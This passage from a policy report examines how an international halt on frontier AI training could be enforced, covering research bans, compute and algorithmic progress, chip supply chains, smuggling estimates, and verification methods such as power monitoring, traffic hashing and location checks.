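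The closest legal precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Under the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file, and stays secret unless officials release it. Courts have not settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

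Nuclear secrecy was easier to establish because most of the knowledge came from a secret government programme, whereas AI methods are already in thousands of public papers. A treaty only has to keep g low from now on, and g depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so the existing papers are less of a problem than they seem. But these discoveries will build on published work, and a rule that is easy to apply to bomb designs would be much harder to apply to an idea about statistics.

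### Objections to a research ban

The most obvious objection to restricting algorithmic research is that nobody could enforce the restriction. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely monitor such research, largely because of political and practical difficulties. A researcher can try a better training method with a laptop and a few rented chips, and the work looks like ordinary programming. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Barnett also worries about secret state programmes, since a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its classified research, whether or not it is hiding anything.

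Advocates reply that a ban can slow research greatly without catching everyone, because most researchers want legal, well-paid jobs and want to publish. Scher and colleagues would first target funding and publication, and cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top AI researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing their absence. On this view, a ban would work best against large, well-funded teams, which have produced most recent progress, and worst against a few gifted people working alone.

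Restrictions on human researchers become far less effective if AI systems can do AI research, Barnett writes. Interviews and employment records don't help when the researcher is a copy of a model. Anthropic says Claude already leads some of its research, so this part of the MIRI plan may be becoming outdated faster than any other.

Critics also object, with reason, that a research ban would restrict scientific freedom. Officials would decide which mathematical ideas people may teach, and foreign governments would question scientists about their work. The ban would also keep hospitals and universities from using new methods that make training cheaper. The exemption for specific applications would help them only in part, because many useful applications start from a general model. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions can be narrow, but admit that they might have to be "somewhat broad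 within AI". A government could also abuse these powers. But without a research ban, a lasting halt would eventually require monitoring private computers, which would affect many more people.

A cap on compute might encourage the research that undermines it, because researchers have more reason to look for methods that need less compute when it is scarce. The usual example is DeepSeek, which built its V3 model under hardware constraints. The MIRI draft weakens this incentive by allowing only approved methods in monitored runs. A company that found a better method couldn't legally use it on a large scale, though people who planned to cheat would still want it.

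The hardest case for a training limit is a way of building AI that needs little computing. Human brains learn from much less data than language models do, so far more efficient methods must be possible. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not survive if such an approach succeeded. They reserve the right to restrict research on brain-inspired AI, detailed maps of neural wiring and other alternatives if these look promising, but concede that a small project might need only a few researchers and common hardware. Some critics conclude that governments would be monitoring the wrong thing, and that a ban on large training runs would push talent towards the alternatives. A ban might have that effect, but people are already free to look for such an approach, with far more money and computing than they would have under a halt. The possibility is therefore mainly a reason to doubt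 that a halt could last, and a weak argument that a halt would make things worse.

### How much progress depends on large experiments

All these calculations treat g as constant, but a halt might lower it even without a research ban, because it would forbid the largest experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that AI companies often use a large part of their compute for experiments, and lists a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck to further progress.

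The most direct evidence is Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), which listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and worked out from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. About half could also have been developed with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, which is less than the 10²² that the MIRI draft lets anyone use freely. A quarter took almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a whole model. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

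His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models, and post-training, so they may understate how much compute the research used. But the researchers had no particular reason to save compute and could probably have managed with less. Compute requirements are also rising. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and a halt would make that work much harder.

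A limit that blocks half of the innovations may block more or less than half of the progress, because a few innovations can account for most of the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half a percent of 10²², so their work would have been legal under a halt. The better balance came from a DeepMind study that trained more than 400 models, and a halt would probably have prevented the study in that form.

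The transformer's advantage also grows with scale. In small experiments, it was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern continues, total efficiency gains at 10²³ FLOP would be more than 20,000-fold. Much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas might then come from running one old idea on ever more chips, and that part would stop when training runs stopped growing. But extending such small experiments to 10²³ FLOP is a bold extrapolation. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, which people could keep making during a halt.

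*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI firms to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute, measured as an elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that more researchers can largely make up for less compute, and a value of 0 means that they can't make up for it at all. The estimate is 2.58 if total research compute is what matters, but −0.10, or effectively zero, if what matters is the number of experiments close to frontier size. Nobody has been able to test which assumption is correct, so the data don't settle whether researchers can replace compute.

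Frontier-sized experiments may be essential for improving frontier-sized models, but someone trying to get more out of 10²⁴ FLOP during a halt needs a method that works at 10²⁴ FLOP, and can learn a good deal about it from legal runs a hundred times smaller. The shortage of large experiments would therefore do more to prevent a leap after the halt than to stop the gradual weakening of the limit during it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* similarly argues that most past innovations wouldn't have happened without cheap compute for trial and error, but that restrictions on hardware will still fail eventually.

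### When the halt ends

Some critics think a halt would be dangerous even if it worked, because it would create what they call an overhang. Chips would get cheaper and methods would improve while training larger models was banned. When the halt ended, developers would use all of these gains at once, and AI would advance in one jump that left no time to find and fix problems along the way. Holden Karnofsky had the same worry in 2023.

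The size of the jump depends on what else the treaty restricts. If a halt lasts five years, training methods become three times as efficient each year, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, a developer with the same budget could then train a model that would have needed about 900 times as much compute when the halt began (3⁵ × 1.3⁵). If restrictions on research held algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the figure would be about 28. The ban on better chip designs would reduce it further, and the MIRI draft also lets the two governments limit how many AI chips factories make.

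A 900-fold jump after a five-year halt would still leave AI well behind where it would have been without the halt. If frontier training compute had kept growing fourfold a year, compute and efficiency together would have grown about 250,000-fold over those five years. But critics are mainly worried about speed, and a 900-fold jump in a few months would be much faster than any advance so far.

Advocates reply that governments can lift the limit in steps and test models after each one. A declining limit makes this easier, because the gentlest first step is to stop lowering it. Legal models would then improve only as fast as methods did. In the *Rosetta Stone* estimates, better methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year at a fixed amount of compute, while the frontier has been gaining about 0.55. Progress would resume at roughly half its recent pace, and governments could raise the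 limit later if the tests went well.

This works only if the treaty is still in force when the halt ends. If it collapses because one power withdraws, nobody will manage the steps, and every developer with enough chips will try to use five years of stored-up progress at once. The more progress has built up, the more a government could gain by leaving first.

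## The chip supply chain and the chips already sold

A training limit works only if inspectors can find the chips that a large run needs. They would have to follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find because nobody has a complete list of where they are.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, usually one of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5% of the total for the five designers it lists. Google sold 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

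The American designers outsource manufacturing, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues estimate that in 2025 TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips. They add that most AI chips were made with versions of a single manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants could run. TSMC's nearest competitors are Samsung and Intel.

Factories build chips in layers, using light to print each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it.

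The processor also needs very fast access to a model's weights, so designers surround it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does much of the next stage, advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo then build the finished chips into servers, often eight to a server, and sell them to data-centre operators.

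Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at the factories that make the processors and the memory, and continue through packaging, testing and server assembly. They would also track the EUV machines. Inspectors could ignore phones and laptops, because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could also compare reports from different stages. If a packaging plant reported 100,000 chips with six memory stacks each, the memory makers should have delivered about 600,000 stacks, and a much larger delivery would suggest that somebody was making unreported chips.

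The draft treaty restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other as long as the treaty's staff tracked the sale. Selling chip-making equipment, even to another member, would need the agreement of both the United States and China. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that built its own chip factories and then left the treaty could keep making them for much longer. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor equipment. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

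Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as part of China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC.

### How many chips there are and who has them

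Monitoring the factories would do nothing about the chips that have already left them. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total sold by the end of 2025. Fewer were in use, because new chips have to wait for buildings and electricity, and owners retire old ones.

The total has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The five designers in Voronoi's list sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing at that rate, buyers got another 22 million or so in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to over 40 million. This is an extrapolation, but it fits what is known about Google's chips. They made up a little over a fifth of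 sales at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them, again a little over a fifth of the 9 million that the trend implies for that quarter.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from companies like these. Inspectors could therefore account for more than two-thirds of the world's stock by dealing with the five owners, which all keep detailed records of what they own.

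The distribution by country is just as uneven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of customs records which found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch's ownership figures give Chinese companies only a little over 5%, but leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times report that Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China's share to about 9%, close to the 10% from customs records.

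These are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI estimates who owns what partly from analysts' reports and from how much the companies say they spend on equipment. It has no complete breakdown of the owners it groups under "Other". The data are weakest for China, where the Federal Reserve (2026) uses only systems that Epoch could verify and treats the totals as a lower bound. Treaty inspectors could demand the companies' own records and would know much more, at least about honest owners.

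### Why the missing few per cent matter

Some people think inspectors can ignore old chips, because new ones will soon far outnumber them. If the world's stock triples in a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the chips from the start of the year make up only a third of the total by the end.

Scher and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s can do the same amount of training in a month even if somebody else buys another 20 million. At half speed, it would take about four months to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs up to 2025. Such a cluster would have been 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

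An inspectorate that located 99% of the chips would miss 200,000 H100-equivalents if there were 20 million in the world, and 400,000 if there were 40 million. If sales keep growing at the recent rate, the total will pass 100 million in about another year, and the missing 1% will be over a million. Each year of delay therefore increases the number of chips missed, even if inspectors find the same share. The missing chips would be most dangerous if one owner had gathered them in one place, and much less dangerous if they were scattered across thousands of university storage rooms.

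Hidden chips wear out, and under a treaty their owner would struggle to replace them. But better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. If half of a hidden cluster failed within three years while training became three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips could do training that would have required a cluster more than 13 times the size of the original at the start. The case for leaving old chips alone therefore depends on the restrictions on research working well.

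### The 16-chip rule

The draft treaty would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected at over 25 gigabits a second (faster than a home connection), or are used together on one job. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because very few private individuals own that much hardware. Sixteen H100s would also need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even with fast 8-bit arithmetic.

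The limit is stricter than it sounds because chips have improved. Each Nvidia B200 counts as more than two H100s, so an ordinary server with eight B200s would exceed the limit. A small company or university department with one such server would have to declare it, though Scher and colleagues probably had larger installations in mind.

The owner of a group of chips over the limit would keep them but lose control of where they are. Big data centres could stay in place and keep running existing models under supervision. Smaller groups might have to move to a monitored site, where the owner could still use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't think this is very onerous, since people who rent cloud computing already work this way. It might be more onerous for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines for legal reasons.

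Each government would have 120 days to find these groups of chips, move them to declared sites and hand over a register with serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap and sell it.

### How inspectors would search

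Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest clusters, because they can break the training limit fastest and are the easiest to find. The table gives their estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and how soon inspectors should register them. The electricity figures assume 700 watts for each H100, doubled because, according to Epoch AI, a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips.

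| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 140 kilowatts |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 22 kilowatts |

Clusters of most sizes would be registered at about the time they could finish a prohibited run. A developer who ignored the treaty from the first day might therefore complete one small illegal run before inspectors arrived, but wouldn't have time for many. But the largest clusters could reach the limit within hours, so inspectors would have to be on site when the treaty came into force.

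Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are. A site that draws 140 megawatts needs its own substation and heavy transmission lines, which satellites can see, and it gives off a lot of heat. Someone could hide chips in a facility that has another reason to use that much power, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors would visit these facilities to check that they were still doing their usual work. These methods work for clusters of about 10,000 chips or more. A cluster of 1,000 uses no more electricity than many factories and hospitals, so its power consumption wouldn't distinguish it from them.

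For clusters of that size, inspectors would rely mainly on records and interviews. They would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with what owners had declared. If a firm had bought 2,000 chips and declared 500, it would have to account for the other 1,500. Inspectors could also interview the people who build data centres, install their cooling and repair their servers.

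The smallest clusters would need ordinary police work. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips, watch repair shops and second-hand dealers, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could also offer to buy chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues think such offers could bring a large share of a country's chips into monitored sites.

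A government has all of these powers at home but few of them abroad. American inspectors couldn't run a sting operation in Shenzhen, and would have to rely on satellites, samples of sales records, inspections, informants and their own spies. Scher and colleagues think these methods are workable because even a secret government project would probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point, and would involve a lot of people. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, clusters of 1,000 may or may not be, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

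The treaty text gives governments 120 days to deal with every cluster over the limit, but the plan in the appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. If the plan is realistic, every large country would be in breach of the treaty after four months, and nobody could tell whether a government was being slow or dishonest. A longer legal deadline for small clusters would solve this with little loss of safety, since a cluster of 100 chips needs almost four months to reach the limit.

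### What smuggling says about the search

Smuggling is a rough test of whether governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have kept getting around the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

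Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and then reach somebody in China. First, it added up the chips mentioned in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers that journalists had found by the likely sales of each, and got about 700,000.

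The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. The first depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It says the evidence isn't good enough to choose a figure with confidence.

In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse several people at Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to a front company, which allegedly passed most of them on to China through brokers. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to put so many servers, and the defendants set out thousands of dummies to deceive auditors and inspectors. A treaty's inspectors would therefore have to check that the servers they counted were real.

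A count did turn up a shortfall at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it surveyed the company's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch cites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. But investigators learned from the count that chips were missing and roughly how many, and a treaty's inspectors would need the same information before they started looking.

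Customs records can also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch thinks this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggling would probably be harder under a treaty. The American government is now trying to keep chips out of China without the Chinese government's willing help, and selling restricted chips inside China isn't illegal. If China joined the treaty, its police would be looking for the same chips. But Nvidia's records don't show where the chips already smuggled are, and 1% of them, used together, could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about two days. Chinese companies might be reluctant to declare them for fear of American sanctions, so the treaty would probably need an amnesty.

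### What sellers already check

Existing export rules require some of the checks that a treaty would need. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell China the H200 (an improved H100) and weaker chips case by case. Until then, its default had been to refuse them. Under the new rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. A seller may ship China at most half as much computing power in a given product as it has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely, to keep out military users.

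The draft treaty could build on third-party testing, volume limits and customer screening. These are mostly conditions on the sale, though, and a treaty would also need someone to return regularly and count the chips. Nvidia does sometimes visit its customers. Epoch recounts that a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so big that Nvidia's staff had to carry out an inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

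ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a general requirement that sellers find out who their customers are, the United States can't enforce even its current rules or know how China is using its computing power.

Legal H200 sales would add to China's computing power, which is why many Americans oppose them. They also have an advantage for anyone planning a treaty, because licensed chips, unlike smuggled ones, have known buyers. In April 2026, Nvidia was still preparing to export the H200, and Epoch called the new rule's effect on legal shipments uncertain. Sales also depend on Beijing, which restricted imports of the weaker H20 when Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025.

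### Stopping production and leaving the old chips alone

Under another proposal, from February 2026, governments would avoid the search by stopping the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. Owners could keep the chips they had. The argument is that chip factories, unlike data centres, are hard to hide. An advanced factory costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and can't operate without ASML's machines. Inspectors would watch a handful of sites instead of thousands, and nobody would have to judge what any chip was being used for.

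A production stop would be much easier to enforce than the MIRI plan, and it would keep the number of chips from doubling again. But it wouldn't by itself stop the frontier from advancing. The 20 million H100-equivalents in existence at the end of 2025 are enough for 200 clusters of 100,000, each of which could match the largest training run of that time in about four months. The leading companies could go on training more capable models for years with the chips they had, especially as algorithms improved. A production stop would slow them by denying them the extra computing power they expected to buy.

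The proposal treats smuggled chips as unimportant because frontier training takes clusters of more than 50,000 chips. That may be true of the largest models, but DeepSeek trained V3, which came close to the frontier, on 2,048.

Stopping production would also harm weather forecasters, hospitals and scientists, who use the same chips and couldn't replace the ones that failed. Scher and colleagues would allow production to continue for this reason, and would ban it only if monitoring the factories and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. The two approaches could also be combined by pausing production while inspectors searched for the existing chips, which would at least keep the number they had to find from growing. Others would go further and dismantle the chips and the factories.

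### China's own chip industry

The supply chain is easy to monitor because so few companies can do each step, and China is spending heavily to develop its own companies that can. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes them with older lithography machines that have to print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. CXMT, the main Chinese memory company, is trying to make high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip.

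So far, China is a long way behind. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

These percentages are reassuring about who will win a race, but they are much less informative about whether a treaty could be enforced. If Nvidia's sales grow in line with the market, it will sell roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 4% of that is 800,000. American sales records would not help find these chips, which would outnumber the estimated total of smuggled chips and be enough to train a great many prohibited models.

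Those records already cover less of what China is buying. In 2025, Huawei nominally overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China because Nvidia's legal exports had stopped. To track new Chinese chips, inspectors would therefore need access to SMIC's factories and Huawei's order books. The Chinese government could grant that access and later withdraw it.

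## Controls built into chips and checks on their use

Inspectors can locate a chip without knowing what its owner is doing with it. The same H100 can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon, and a halt that leaves existing models in service has to prevent the training while allowing the other use. Inspectors must therefore either recognise training when it happens or set the chips up so that training isn't practical.

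### How training differs from inference

The clearest difference is in how much data passes between chips. Scher (2025), in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes a standard training setup in which the developer divides the chips into pods of, say, 64, and each pod trains a copy of the model on different data. After every step, the pods exchange weight changes so that the copies stay the same.

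For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a pod has to send roughly 200 gigabytes per training step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 160 gigabits a second. A pod that serves customers sends out only text. Even if it produces 100,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes each, it sends 0.16 gigabits a second, a thousandth as much.

Training also uses more memory than inference. Inference needs the weights and a record of the conversations in progress. Common training methods store the weights, the latest correction to each weight, and running averages of earlier corrections. This takes around 16 bytes per weight, compared with two for inference.

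Inspectors can also check inference by repeating it. Running the same weights on the same question with the same random numbers should give almost the same answer. If an operator claims that a permitted model wrote an answer but a re-run gives a very different one, the operator probably used another model.

Reinforcement learning makes these differences less useful because much of it is ordinary inference. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, inference is about 77% of the computation. A developer could generate the text at one site and train the model at another, and the first site would look much like a chatbot service. That site would need updated weights now and then, but sending 200 gigabytes takes only 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and reinforcement learning can often work with slightly outdated weights.

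Inspectors could still catch this by looking for the update calculations at the training site, or by re-running the declared model and finding that its answers differ from the writing site's. But neither check helps if the developer uses an unchanged, permitted model to write examples for later training, because that really is inference.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors can currently tell training from inference, but this may get harder as the two become more alike. The distinction may also stop being a good basis for rules, since longer inference now adds capability too.

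### Measuring the electricity

Training and inference also draw current in different patterns, which inspectors can measure without the operator's help. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the idling and inference recordings, so that it would flag anything that looked different.

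The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson also ran it continuously on a day of recordings in which the chip sometimes switched from inference to training. It detected all 188 training episodes that counted towards the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

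Earlier researchers had instead trained classifiers on labelled examples of both kinds of work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97% accuracy this way and Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98%. Against some disguises that the classifiers had not learned, detection fell as low as 48% in the first study and 43% in the second, though Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% with a second test. If a method learns only what permitted work looks like, inspectors don't have to guess how somebody might cheat.

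Kimpson's experiment is encouraging but small. It used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about one six-hundredth the size of the 100-billion-weight example, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would also produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands at once, but they would then miss more of the small runs.

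The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out something the operator is allowed to do, the alarm stays on almost constantly while the operator does it, and inspectors notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore want to control what the chips run during the recording.

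### Slower links between chips

Inspectors wouldn't need to recognise training if they could make it too slow to be practical. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with low-bandwidth cables, which carry enough data for inference but not for large training runs. With a limit of one gigabit a second between pods, the pod in the example above would still have six times the bandwidth it needs to serve customers. Training with other pods would require 27 minutes of data exchange after every ten seconds of computation.

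This method is attractive because it works with existing chips, but Scher calls it early-stage research. Nobody has settled how large the pods should be or how low the limit should be, and better methods for training over slow connections would make it less effective.

Slow links between pods also do nothing to limit training inside a single pod. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a pod of 64 H100s would take about six months to reach the 10²⁴ limit for new models, but only 18 days to reach the 10²³ limit for post-training. Inspectors could insist on smaller pods, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs at least 25 H100s to hold it. Slow links therefore protect well against large pre-training runs but poorly against post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

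### Records that inspectors can check later

Another approach is to have operators report how they used their chips and then check a sample. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep records of how each training run produced its weights. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of secret training.

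Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, move the record-keeping outside the chips. Their design works as follows:

1. A device on every line into and out of the data centre calculates a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data, but doesn't reveal what the data are.
2. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
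3. Later, inspectors pick some hashes at random and demand the matching data.
4. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and compares the results without showing inspectors the contents.

If a fraction *p* of the records are false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. Re-running 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a 100-billion-weight model would take about 21 minutes on one H100.

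Large sites need more checks because a prohibited run is a smaller share of their computation. At half speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 0.06% of the total. If the same share of the records were false, inspectors would need about 5,000 checks for a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, which is still little work.

The device is meant to keep a secretly trained model from leaving the building, though it wouldn't prevent the training itself. Sending out the model's weights would create hundreds of gigabytes of traffic that matched no declared work, and the model's answers would fail a re-run. This only works if someone guards the building to make sure it has no other lines out.

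Re-runs also don't match perfectly, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding errors can change a word. Inspectors have to accept small mismatches, which makes it possible to hide a little data.

The design has a political advantage because neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can see that they receive only hashes. So far the design is only a specification, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

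### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The control closest to becoming law is a check on a chip's location. A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites the engineer Tim Fist as saying that the method can identify the country a chip is in.

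The US Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some way of checking that exported AI chips haven't been diverted to countries such as China. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could of course meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

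On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Act may not lead to signal-based checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement, and periodic on-site audits would be enough to meet it. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, points out that periodic audits needn't be surprise visits, so a dishonest owner could move chips before the auditors arrive.

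Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would itself require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is well under 1% of the world's AI computing power. Customers install the program on their servers, and it sends readings to Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine, but only for the two newest generations, which do not include the H100.

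These measures would help a treaty's inspectors find smuggled chips, but they don't show what a chip is doing. The Act also covers only exported chips, while most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. China would hardly accept a system that tracks exported chips and reports to American officials but doesn't cover American data centres.

### Licences that expire and remote halts

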